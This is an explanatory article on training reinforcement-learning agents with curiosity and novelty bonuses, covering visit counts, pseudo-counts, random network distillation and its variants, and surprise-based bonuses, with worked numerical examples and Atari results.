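# Curiosity and novelty bonuses as an agent's only reward: how agents are trained this way and what the results show

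## Training without a task reward, and two ways to judge a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions in its environment earn the most reward. In most applications, a designer writes the reward for a particular task, such as winning at chess or moving a robot forward. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also tried rewards that the agent computes from its own experience, given when it encounters something new or something it failed to predict. They usually add this curiosity reward to the task reward, but sometimes they train the agent on curiosity alone. Some agents trained this way have learned to play video games, walk or keep a rally going. Others did no better than chance or stayed in front of a source of random noise.

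These experiments are relevant to how we judge rewards in general. One way is to train an agent on the reward and look at what the agent does. Another is to examine the reward itself and ask how well it expresses what the designer wants. The two checks often agree for an ordinary task reward, but they can easily disagree for a curiosity reward because it doesn't describe any task.

### An agent in a corridor

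For example, an agent might start in the first cell of a five-cell corridor with the exit in the fifth. At each time step it moves one cell left or right, except that moving left from the first cell leaves it where it is. Its state is the cell it is in. Its policy is the rule it acts by, which gives the probability of each possible move in each state. Learning means changing the policy based on experience.

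Suppose the designer pays 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step. The agent's objective is the return, meaning the sum of all the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, define it in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ the one after that, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the exit collects 0, 0, 0, 1, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it steps back once on the way it needs six moves, and the return drops to 0.9⁵, about 0.59. With γ at 1 both walks would earn exactly 1 and the agent would have no reason to hurry. The chapter has an exercise on this point, about a maze-running robot that shows no improvement however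 long it trains.

If the corridor is lengthened to 500 cells, an agent that steps left or right at random needs about 250,000 steps on average to reach the exit. Until an agent first reaches it, every reward it receives is 0, so nothing in its experience favours one policy over another. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as the problem of sparse reward and note that it can leave an agent wandering aimlessly for long periods even when the goal is simple and easy to identify.

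### Task reward and bonus

The reward at the exit is a task reward, meaning it encodes what the designer wants done. Much of the literature calls it extrinsic. Suppose the designer removes it and instead rewards the agent for standing in cells it has seldom visited, most for a first visit and a little less on each return. This is a bonus, or intrinsic reward. For a new agent, the cells ahead give more reward than the cells behind, so a learning agent heads down the corridor and sooner or later steps through the exit, although its reward isn't based on reaching the exit.

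Designers can combine a curiosity bonus with the task reward. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the usual formula, a weighted sum r = α·r_int + β·r_ext, where r_int is the bonus and r_ext is the task reward. When an agent trains on curiosity alone, β is 0, though experimenters may still record the task reward to measure the result. Many writers use "bonus" in both cases, but *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) reserves the word for methods that add something to the task reward, and classifies methods that ignore the task reward as "reward-free exploration".

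Unlike the task reward, the bonus depends on what the agent has already experienced. Standing in the third cell earns the same task reward on the first visit and the thousandth, but the bonus falls from large to almost nothing. Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward as a static function of the environment, one that does not depend on the agent's previous experience there. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it purely from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment.

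The standard theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. With a bonus, the cell number is no longer enough, because the next reward also depends on how often the agent has visited each cell. Either the state must include that record, or the reward for the same cell will keep changing. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) include the record, at least for the reward. Their reward function receives the agent's whole lifetime history, across all its attempts at the task. They argue that this input is crucial for the reward to reflect things such as how often the agent has visited a state.

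A bonus also shrinks as the agent's visits add up or its predictions improve, and in a small, predictable world it shrinks almost to zero. A task reward of 1 for reaching the exit, by contrast, is still 1 after a million episodes (an episode is one complete attempt, from start to finish).

"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" do not mean "inside the agent" and "outside the agent". Hunger arises inside an animal, but Aubret and colleagues class the search for food as extrinsically motivated because its purpose is to get food. Sutton and Barto count every reward as external to the agent, even one that a robot computes inside its own body, because the agent cannot change the computation at will.

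### Novelty, surprise and two kinds of uncertainty

Novelty measures how rarely the agent has encountered something, and surprise measures how far the agent's prediction was from what then happened. The two often coincide, but they lead to different bonuses. Aubret and colleagues treat them as separate classes of method, alongside a third for learning skills.

Suppose a lamp in the third cell of the corridor is lit or dark at random at each time step, with even odds. By the hundredth visit, neither sight is novel, but the agent still cannot predict which comes next, so each step can still surprise it. Conversely, suppose a door opens onto a room identical to the previous ten. The room is novel because the agent has never been there, but the agent may have predicted the view almost perfectly.

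The lamp also shows the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. When the agent first arrives, it does not know whether the lamp is lit always, half the time or one time in ten. The agent can learn this by watching the lamp, so this uncertainty is reducible, or epistemic. However many times it visits, it cannot know whether the lamp will be lit on the next step, and this uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric.

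Sutton and Barto's textbook describes an environment by a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. Reducible uncertainty is the agent's ignorance of p. Irreducible uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that remains even if the agent knows p perfectly. Entropy is the standard measure of this spread. Belikov notes that a variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of one bit, and that in a deterministic environment the entropy of the next state, given the current state and the action, is zero. The lamp adds one bit at every step, however much the agent learns.

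A bonus equal to raw prediction error does not separate the two kinds. It rewards the agent for errors caused by the lamp's randomness as well as for errors the agent could learn to avoid, and the rewards from the lamp never stop. Researchers call such a source a noisy TV. A novelty bonus does not automatically avoid this problem either. If a screen of random dots replaced the lamp, nearly every picture on it would be new to the agent.

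### Where the idea came from

The psychology of intrinsic motivation is about forty years older than the software based on it. Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when someone engages in it "for its own sake" rather than to solve a specific practical problem (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). A later article with the same main title (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) traces the phrase to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys, which would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward.

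Behaviour of this kind was a problem for the leading theory of the day. Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things an animal has learned to associate with satisfying those needs. Yet hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and would cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Singh and colleagues recount two reasons why most psychologists rejected the idea that animals explore because they have learned to associate exploring with rewards such as food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned many such associations. And something an animal has learned to associate with food stops motivating it unless the two keep occurring together, whereas the chance to explore continues to motivate it without food. The evidence favours an evolved drive to explore.

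Singh and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with first proposing to give an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm a reward for curiosity. His 1991 papers rewarded a learning controller either for the errors of its world model or for the model's improvement, and researchers have weighed those two options ever since. Sutton's 1990 work on mazes that change over time is an early source for the other family of bonuses, which depend on how often or how recently the agent has tried something.

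In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan published a typology that sorts proposed intrinsic rewards by what they measure. Knowledge-based rewards, which include novelty and surprise, compare what the agent encounters with what it knows or expects. Competence-based rewards measure how well the agent achieves goals it sets itself. A smaller "morphological" group depends only on relations among the things the agent currently perceives. In a related paper, summarised by Aubret and colleagues, Oudeyer and Kaplan proposed a general test, which is that an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they mean. A bonus for unseen screens meets this test, but a bonus for picking up keys does not, because the designer has to know what a key is and that keys are useful.

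### Two standards for a reward

Singh and colleagues went on to ask where a reward should come from in the first place, and their answer is the clearest statement of what one can call the behaviour standard. They call the task the optimal reward problem, and three of the four authors had sketched it a year earlier in Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. It starts from an agent with a fixed way of learning, a set of candidate reward functions, and a range of environments in which the agent should do well. A fitness function then gives a score to the agent's entire history in an environment, much as reproductive success scores an animal's life. For each candidate reward, let the agent spend its lifetime learning from that reward, and score what it did. The best reward is the one with the highest expected score:

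r\* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when the agent learns from r, F is the fitness function, and E is the average over environments. A reward is good if the agent that learns from it ends up with high fitness, even if r does not resemble F. On this view, curiosity and the taste for food are rewards of the same kind. Evolution supplied both because they led to offspring, though curiosity did so less directly. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success.

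Zheng and colleagues later tackled the problem with neural networks, using the total task reward over an agent's lifetime as the measure of fitness. One of their test worlds, Empty Rooms, has an invisible goal that stays in place for the 200 episodes of one lifetime and moves before the next. The reward function had to work for a new, untrained agent in each lifetime. The search should find a reward that first sends the agent to places it has not visited and, once it has found the goal, sends it back there. The learned rewards did encourage agents to explore uncertain states, so the search can produce something like a novelty bonus without anyone writing it in. However, the search used the task reward throughout, so this result did not come from curiosity alone.

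The fidelity standard judges a reward by how closely its ranking of outcomes matches the designer's. Sutton and Barto, its best-known advocates, advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In chess, for example, the designer should reward the program for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might then find ways to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Knowledge of how to play belongs elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy.

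Barto co-wrote both positions, and the textbook allows for exceptions. Sutton and Barto accept that, because an agent has limited time, computing power and information, it can sometimes get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. In their example, animals cannot sense the nutritional value of most of what they eat, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes.

In the corridor, one can judge fidelity without training an agent, by writing down possible walks and comparing how they are ranked. The designer and the task reward both rank every walk that reaches the exit above every walk that does not. The visit bonus ranks walks by how unfamiliar their cells are, which matches the designer's ranking only so far as unfamiliar cells lie on the way out. To judge behaviour, one has to train an agent on each reward and count exits, and the count applies only to that agent,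 that corridor and that amount of training. Either reward would probably work in a corridor of five cells, but in one of 500 cells, with a few thousand steps allowed, an agent trained on the task reward would most likely never receive it.

### The games that serve as tests

Most of the experiments use video games, because researchers can hide a game's score from the agent and still use it to measure performance. The Atari games are several dozen titles for a late-1970s home console, which researchers run in an emulator. The agent sees the screen and controls the joystick. *Montezuma's Revenge* is notoriously hard because the player must get past ladders, a rope and a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points, and random play almost never manages this. In *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), the player progresses by moving right, and researchers measure the distance covered or the levels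 cleared. VizDoom, based on the 1993 shooter *Doom*, gives the agent a first-person view of three-dimensional rooms, often with an object to find. Craftax (2024) generates a new two-dimensional world for every episode, with materials to gather, tools to make and dungeons underground. The agent is scored on a long list of achievements, starting with simple ones such as collecting wood.

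## Choosing a bonus: rewarding rarely seen states

The simplest novelty bonus needs only a table with one row for each state. When the agent enters a state, it adds one to that state's visit count, n, and receives a bonus of 1/√n. In the corridor, the agent gets 1 for its first visit to a cell, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. By then it has received about 18.6 in total from that cell, and another visit would bring about a tenth of the bonus for an unvisited cell.

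The bonus uses a square root because the typical error of an average estimated from n tries shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bonus therefore roughly tracks how wrong the agent could still be. Strehl and Littman built an algorithm on this in 2008. Their agent estimates from experience where each move leads and what reward it earns. It then chooses moves as though each one's reward were the estimated reward plus β/√n, where n counts how often the agent has tried that move in that state and β sets the weight of the bonus. Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent fails to act near-optimally grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) starts from this algorithm.

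A bonus can also fade faster. A bonus of 1/n is 1 at the first visit, 0.25 at the fourth and 0.01 at the hundredth. Kolter and Ng (2009) used a bonus close to this and proved a weaker result: on all but a polynomial number of steps, the agent does as well as its initial beliefs about the environment allow. Both proofs concern agents that also receive a task reward, and the policy they guarantee is one that maximises that reward. For agents trained on curiosity alone, the proofs are at most a reason to give the bonus this shape.

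### Why a table of counts fails on images

Counting only works if states recur. An agent soon visits each of the corridor's five states many times, but an agent that learns from a screen almost never sees the same picture twice. Bellemare and colleagues shrink each Atari screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still leaves 8¹⁷⁶⁴ possible pictures, a number with about 1,600 digits. In *Freeway*, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, the cars are in different places each time the chicken reaches the other side. A table of counts would therefore record nearly every frame as a first visit, and nearly every step would get the same bonus of 1, leaving the agent no reason to prefer one direction to another.

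The agent needs a number that is close to zero for an image unlike any it has seen and large for an image that resembles many earlier ones, even if that exact image has never appeared.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues get this number from a density model, a program that learns from a sequence of observations and assigns a probability to any observation, including ones it has never seen. In their example, a commuter who has just moved to a city notes each morning whether it is rainy or sunny, whether she is early or late, and whether the station is busy or quiet. One of her first ten mornings was sunny, late and quiet, and the other nine were rainy, early and busy. She has never had a sunny, late and busy morning, so its visit count is 0. But if she treats the three features as independent, she gives such a morning a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009, because she has seen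 each of these conditions before.

A probability of 0.02 doesn't determine a count, since it could mean 2 sightings in 100 or 200 in 10,000. The two cases differ in how far the probability moves after one more sighting. A third sighting in 101 raises the estimate to about 0.03, while a 201st in 10,001 hardly changes it.

Let p be the probability that the model gives an observation, and p′ the probability it gives the same observation after one more training step on it. Now suppose that both numbers came from ordinary counting, with N sightings of this observation among n in total. One more sighting adds one to each, so

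p = N/n  and  p′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

That makes two equations with two unknowns, N and n. From the first, n = N/p. Putting this into the second gives p′(N/p + 1) = N + 1, and solving for N gives

N = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p)

This is the pseudo-count. If p = 0.02 and p′ = 0.03, then N = 0.02 × 0.97/0.01 = 1.94. The model's probabilities have changed as they would if the agent had seen this observation about twice in 97 observations (1.94/97 is 0.02, and 2.94/98 is 0.03). If the extra training step had raised the probability only to 0.021, N would have been 19.58. The probability of the commuter's unseen morning rises from 0.009 to about 0.030, which gives a pseudo-count of about 0.4.

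If the density model is a table of frequencies, the formula returns the true visit count. The formula requires that training on an observation never makes that observation less probable. Bellemare and colleagues reject the simpler-looking method of multiplying p by the number of observations so far, because the probabilities from many models, including neural networks, need not have any simple relation to that number.

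The Atari experiments used a fast, simple model that goes through the shrunken screen pixel by pixel, estimates the probability of each shade from the neighbouring pixels above and to the left, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole screen. The first test had no learning agent. In *Freeway*, the joystick was held down for 250,000 frames, then up for 250,000, and then both were repeated. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side stayed near zero until the first crossing, then grew but stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. By the end, the chicken had crossed 1,285 times and spent about 140,000 frames at the start. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these true counts, and in general their ratios need not match the true ratios either, but they ranked the two events correctly, which is most of what a bonus needs.

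The bonus itself was

0.05/√(N + 0.01)

where the 0.01 only keeps the formula from dividing by zero. A completely new observation pays 0.5, one with a pseudo-count of 1.94 pays about 0.036, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 pays 0.005. Bellemare and colleagues added this to the game's own reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms, the agent had entered 15 rooms after 50 million frames, while the same agent without a bonus had entered two. After 100 million frames its average score was 3,439, higher than any published until then.

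All of these agents also received the game's reward. The 2016 paper includes no run with the pseudo-count bonus alone.

The paper also compares bonuses that fade at different rates on 60 games, again with the game's reward added. After 200 million frames, the 1/√N bonus had the best overall results. The 1/N bonus did poorly, and the paper suggests that it may drop too abruptly from large to small, but calls for more experiments to confirm this. A third bonus was the prediction gain, log p′ − log p, where p and p′ are the probabilities the model gives an observation before and after training on it once more. With p = 0.02 and p′ = 0.03, the prediction gain is 0.41, against 0.52 for 1/N. This bonus did well early in training but finished in the middle.

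For density models that average over many candidate models, they also proved that the information gain, which is how far one observation shifts the weights on the candidates, is at most the prediction gain, which is at most 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count. So an observation that shifts the weights a lot must have a low pseudo-count. A bonus for low pseudo-counts therefore rewards the observations from which the model learns most, but it can also reward rare observations from which the model learns little.

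### Neural density models and hashed counts

To test whether a more accurate density model makes a better bonus, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, replaced the simple model with a small version of PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it. The network had to be small because the agent uses and trains it at every step.

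Neural networks don't fit the theory well. For pseudo-counts to grow in step with real counts, the model must learn less from each new observation, at a rate of about 1/n, where n is the number of training steps so far. PixelCNN trained best at a constant rate, so it kept adjusting to the most recent observations. To compensate, Ostrovski and colleagues multiplied the prediction gain by 0.1/√n and treated negative gains as zero.

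The agent with the PixelCNN bonus reached a higher top score than the one with the older, cruder model's bonus in 52 of 57 games. In *Venture* it scored 1,356 against 82, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* it lost, 2,514 to 3,706. These figures average only three runs each, so the loss may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that a better model of the screen does not always lead to better play.

The PixelCNN bonus also never fell to zero. The agent kept returning to one side of a room in *Montezuma's Revenge* where there were no points to collect, because the change of scene still earned it a small bonus. Ostrovski and colleagues considered this an unexpected benefit, since the remaining bonus marks places that the agent learns to reach again.

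On the hardest games, agents learned quickly with both the bonus and a particular learning rule, but made no significant progress with either one alone. The usual rule updates the value of an action from the next reward and an estimate of what follows, so a reward affects the estimates for earlier actions only one step at a time. A fading bonus may be gone before it affects them. The rule that worked with the bonus mixed in the full sum of rewards that actually followed each action. Judging the bonus by an agent's behaviour therefore also means judging the learning rule used with it.

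They also trained agents on the PixelCNN bonus with the game's reward removed, an experiment the 2016 paper did not include. They reported that these agents reached high scores on games with sparse rewards. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since there were three runs for each setting.

Tang and colleagues (2016) used a method that needs less computation. As Ostrovski and colleagues describe it, the method keeps approximate counts in a hash table. A hash function turns features of a picture into a short code, and the agent counts codes, so pictures with the same code share a count. If the function gives too many pictures the same code, a new room can look like an old one, and if it groups too few together, nearly every frame counts as new.

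### Random network distillation

A density model has to assign a probability to the whole image. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to measure novelty without one. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on. A network's error on almost any prediction problem can therefore measure novelty, even if the problem has nothing to do with the game.

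Their method, usually shortened to RND, uses two networks. The experimenter gives one of them, the target, random weights at the start and never changes them. The target turns any screen into a list of numbers. The numbers have no particular meaning, but the same screen always produces the same list. The other network, the predictor, starts with random weights of its own and trains to produce the same list as the target. (Researchers call it distillation when one network learns to copy another.) Each time the agent reaches a new screen x, both networks compute their lists, and the bonus is the squared distance between them:

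bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the target's list and f̂(x) is the predictor's. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and for some screen the target gives (0.8, −0.3) and the predictor (0.5, 0.1). The bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After each batch of play, the predictor trains on the screens the agent has just met. If it now gives (0.7, −0.2) for the same screen, the bonus falls to 0.02. The error also falls for similar screens, while for screens unlike any in the agent's experience it should stay high.

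Because the target's weights never change, the target cannot adapt to the range of values it receives. If the inputs vary very little, the lists of numbers it outputs also vary very little and carry almost no information about which screen is which. Burda and colleagues therefore whiten the inputs by subtracting each pixel's average so far from its value, dividing by its standard deviation so far, and clipping the result to between −5 and 5. For a pixel with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a value of 150 becomes 2.5, and a value of 250 becomes 7.5, which is clipped to 5. A random agent plays briefly before training to supply the first averages.

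They also rescale the bonus, because raw prediction errors differ widely between games and between stages of training. They divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns, which are the discounted sums of bonus that the agent collects.

How fast the predictor learns also matters. The standard set-up runs 128 copies of the game in parallel and trains the predictor on a randomly chosen quarter of the screens. Burda and colleagues found that running more copies gave higher scores when they held the predictor's batch size constant. If the predictor had trained on all the extra data, it would have learned faster too, and the bonus might have faded before the policy could respond.

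### Does the error really measure novelty?

One objection to RND is that the predictor could in principle match the target on every input, since a network with the target's weights would do so. The predictor's error would then be zero even on screens the agent has never seen, and there would be no bonus.

Burda and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but not the total number of images. The zeros stood for screens the agent has seen many times, and the other digit for rare ones. The more examples of the other digit the training set included, the lower the predictor's error on new images of that digit. Ordinary training therefore did not lead the predictor to copy the target on kinds of images it had rarely seen, so the error worked as a measure of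 rarity.

The test is limited because digits are far simpler than game screens, and all the images were available from the start, whereas an agent's experience arrives in sequence and depends on its own policy. The paper also reports the bonus over one long episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The bonus often jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object, and the largest jump came when the agent reached a torch for the first time.

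"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also gives a theoretical reason for the RND bonus, based on work by Osband and colleagues (2018) on measuring uncertainty. Suppose a large group of networks, each the sum of a fixed random function and a trained one, are all trained to output zero on the data so far. On familiar inputs the trained part cancels the random part, so the networks' outputs agree. On unfamiliar inputs the cancellation fails differently in each network, and the spread of the outputs estimates the uncertainty that more data could reduce. Training a function to cancel a random function is the same problem as training it to copy one, apart from a sign. Each number in RND's output can therefore stand for one member of such a group, and the bonus then estimates how much the members' outputs vary. This is only an approximation, because the members share most of their weights.

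### Four sources of prediction error

A predictor can be wrong because the agent has little experience of something, but it can also be wrong for other reasons. Burda and colleagues list four sources of error:

- Too little data: the predictor has trained on few examples like this one. This is reducible uncertainty, and it is the source that makes prediction error useful as a bonus.
- Randomness: the correct answer varies even when the input is the same. This is irreducible uncertainty.
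- A model that does not fit: the input lacks information that the answer depends on, or the network is too limited to represent the answer.
- Imperfect training: some setting of the weights would give better answers, but the training procedure has not found it.

The lamp in the corridor turns on and off at random. The best prediction of its next state, with 1 for lit and 0 for dark, is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25.

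RND gives the predictor a different task. The predictor receives the picture after the agent's step, when the lamp is already lit or dark, and predicts the target's output for that picture. The target always gives one list of numbers for the lit picture and another for the dark one, so the predictor can learn both. After enough visits its error on each falls towards zero, even though the lamp is still random.

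The same design also avoids prediction errors caused by missing information or by a model that cannot fit the target. The target computes its list from the picture alone, and the predictor receives the same picture. If the predictor is at least as large as the target, some setting of its weights copies the target exactly.

With RND, the predictor can still make errors because of imperfect training or too little data. More data doesn't help much on the screen of random dots. Each picture now has a fixed answer, but the pictures are still random, so nearly every one is new to the predictor.

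An autoencoder provides fixed answers without a random target. It is a network that compresses a picture and then tries to reconstruct it, so the correct answer is the picture itself. Burda and colleagues used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the bonus and kept everything else the same. The agent did better than one with no bonus and worse than one with RND.

### Weaknesses of RND, and repairs

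Because the target is random, nobody chooses which differences between screens it responds to. In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) name two serious drawbacks of RND, which are that it depends on a good random initialisation and that its bonus disappears over time as the predictor learns to match the target. They also found that RND responds to large changes in the state but hardly at all to small ones. This could matter in a game where one missing key changes which doors the player can open.

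They fix this by training the target as well, without using any reward. In one version, they give it pairs of screens. Half the time the two screens are the same, and the target learns to produce matching lists. The rest of the time they are different, and it learns to produce lists a distance of 1 apart. They add noise to the screens so that the target doesn't rely on details. Two other versions use pairs of consecutive screens. In all three, the lists for similar screens end up further apart than in RND. This gives the predictor a harder function to copy, so the bonus varies more and fades more slowly.

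Pecháč and colleagues retrained RND with their own network design and compared it with the three new versions on ten games, adding the game's reward to the bonus in each case. The agent earned 1 for each increase in score, whatever its size. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND averaged 5.33 per episode and the new versions between 7.76 and 8.87. In *Private Eye*, RND averaged 2.41 and the best new version 6.44. In *Venture*, RND did about as well as the best new version, and in *Pitfall!* every agent scored zero. Training the target made its outputs explode in one version, so the researchers had to add a penalty to limit them.

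RND can also give different bonuses to states that have been visited equally often. In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained RND on five states from an agent's stored experience and tracked each state's bonus as visits increased. At the same number of visits, the five bonuses differed considerably. This happens because RND bonuses have no fixed scale, and how fast they fall depends on how the particular network learns.

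Their own method, RDD, adds noise to the target on purpose. Each time the agent visits a state, the target's answer is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with a fixed mean μ and variance σ². The predictor cannot match draws that keep changing, so the best it can do after n visits is to output their average. The average of n independent draws lies at an expected squared distance of σ²/n from the true mean, so the distance between the predictor's output and μ reveals how many visits there have been. With σ = 1, the expected squared distance is 1 after one visit, 0.25 after four and 0.01 after a hundred. RDD pays this distance as the bonus:

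bonus = (1/d)‖f̂(x) − μ‖²

where d is the length of the list. A longer list averages over more draws and gives a steadier estimate, and for images the authors use 512 numbers. Since the bonus compares the predictor with the mean and not with the latest draw, the noise in the target does not itself pay the agent anything.

If σ is zero, every draw equals the mean and RDD becomes RND. Distributional RND, a 2024 method from a team that included several of the same researchers, draws its answers from a limited number of fixed random networks. Fang and colleagues argue that it becomes RDD as the number of networks grows.

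The count is exact only for an ideal predictor that stores a separate average for every state. A real network applies what it learns about one screen to similar ones, and its training lags behind the ideal. Fang and colleagues account for this lag in their analysis and list as a limitation their assumption that the target's distributions for different states are independent.

RDD's bonus also falls as 1/n, not as 1/√n. Bellemare and colleagues found that a 1/√n bonus worked better and a 1/n bonus worked poorly. They used a different learning algorithm and measured the count differently, so their result may not hold for RDD. But a bonus that tracks 1/n accurately may still fade too fast.

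Fang and colleagues tested RDD on four Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks, with the task reward added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RDD scored 8,239, Distributional RND 6,829 and RND 5,494. In *Gravitar*, Distributional RND scored higher than RDD. I would not read much into the size of the margins. Fang and colleagues report a standard error of exactly zero over 100 episodes for several of the rival methods, which is implausible for an average of game scores. Burda and colleagues had also already reported a score of 8,152 for RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*, close to RDD's, in runs of about two billion frames.

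None of these repairs addresses a limit that Burda and colleagues point out themselves. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must get through two locked doors at the end. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut. Opening an easy door earns an immediate reward, and RND gave the agent too little incentive to save its keys, so it finished the level only occasionally. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long stretch of play.

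### What speaks for each choice

When there are few states and the agent revisits them, a table of visit counts is the obvious choice. It is exact, needs no training or initialisation, and has proven guarantees. Most work on learned bonuses is an attempt to get the same behaviour where a table is impossible.

Pseudo-counts are in units that are easy to understand, so an experimenter can compare them with real events, as in *Freeway*. The experimenter can also choose how quickly the bonus fades instead of leaving this to a network's training. However, pseudo-counts require a model of every pixel, which is awkward to run at scale. In one set-up, Bellemare and colleagues ran 16 learners in parallel, each with its own copy of the density model, and had to synchronise the copies every 250,000 steps.

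RND is much easier to run because it computes the bonus with a single pass through a network for each batch of screens. It also works with any learning algorithm and with hundreds of copies of a game at once. But the scale of its bonus is arbitrary, and the bonus depends on a random target whose outputs may not reflect what matters in a given game.

The published scores don't show whether pseudo-counts or RND is better. Pseudo-counts scored 3,439 in *Montezuma's Revenge* after 100 million frames, while RND scored 8,152 after about twenty times as many frames and with a different learning algorithm.

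When the bonus is the agent's only reward, the designer doesn't have to weigh it against a task reward, and multiplying the whole bonus by a constant doesn't change which policy is best. The bonus's lack of units is therefore less of a drawback. The relative sizes of the bonuses for different states, and how quickly they fade, matter more, because the agent has nothing else to learn from. If the bonus fades everywhere, the agent has no reason to do anything in particular, which is an argument for the trained targets of Pecháč and colleagues. However, their scores and those of Fang and colleagues come from agents that also received the task reward. Among the learned bonuses described here, the evidence from training without a task reward comes from the PixelCNN pseudo-count and RND. RND agents trained this way found more than half of the rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

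## Choosing a bonus: rewarding failed predictions

Pseudo-counts and RND compute a bonus from only the observation the agent reaches. The other large family of bonuses also uses the previous observation and the action that led from it to the new one. A forward model, a network that trains on the agent's experience, predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The agent earns a bonus when the prediction is wrong. In a room it has crossed a hundred times, the agent can still earn a bonus by pulling a lever for the first time, because the model has no data on what the lever does.

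### Surprisal

Suppose the forward model gives a probability to everything that might happen next. The surprisal of what did happen is the negative logarithm of its probability:

bonus = −log p(x′ | x, a)

where x is the current observation, a the action and x′ the next observation. With natural logarithms, an outcome that the model gave a probability of 1 earns nothing. A probability of 0.5 earns 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 earns 4.6.

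Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derive this bonus from one they argue would be ideal, the gap between the true probabilities and the model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the logarithm of the true probability minus the logarithm of the model's, averaged over what really happens.

The lamp in the corridor is lit half the time. If the model gives "lit" a probability of 0.9, the average surprisal is 1.20. The lamp's entropy, which no model can remove, accounts for 0.69 of this, and the divergence, which comes from the model's mistake, accounts for 0.51. The agent can't compute the divergence separately because it doesn't know the true probabilities, so Achiam and Sastry use the whole surprisal as the bonus. Once the model has learned that the odds are even, the divergence, which would be the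 ideal bonus, is zero, but the surprisal bonus still averages 0.69.

They accept this flaw because a bonus is most useful long before the model has finished learning, and by then the agent should have found the task reward. That defence doesn't cover an agent trained on curiosity alone, which has no task reward to find. (They also tested learning progress, a bonus for the model's improvement, which fades when the model stops improving.)

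### From surprisal to squared error

In practice, most forward models don't output probabilities. They output one list of numbers, a best guess at the features of the next observation. To turn the guess into a surprisal, one can treat it as the centre of a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same fixed variance σ² for every feature. If the guess is μ, the actual features are y and there are d of them, then

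−log p(y) = ‖y − μ‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) log(2πσ²)

The last term is the same at every step. The other term is the squared distance between the guess and the outcome, multiplied by a constant, so a step with a larger squared error always has a larger surprisal. For this reason, Burda, Edwards and colleagues use the squared error as the bonus in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a different paper from the one that introduced RND.

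Suppose the observations have two features, and the model predicts (0.2, 0.5) for a step where the actual features are (0.6, 0.2). The errors are 0.4 and −0.3, so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. With σ = 1, the surprisal is 0.125 + 1.84, or about 1.96, compared with 1.84 for a perfect prediction. If the model trains on this step and next time predicts (0.5, 0.2), the squared error falls to 0.01.

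Dropping the constant 1.84 lowers every step's reward by the same amount. This doesn't change the best policy if the agent's return continues past the end of each game. If the return stops there, keeping the constant would reward the agent just for staying alive.

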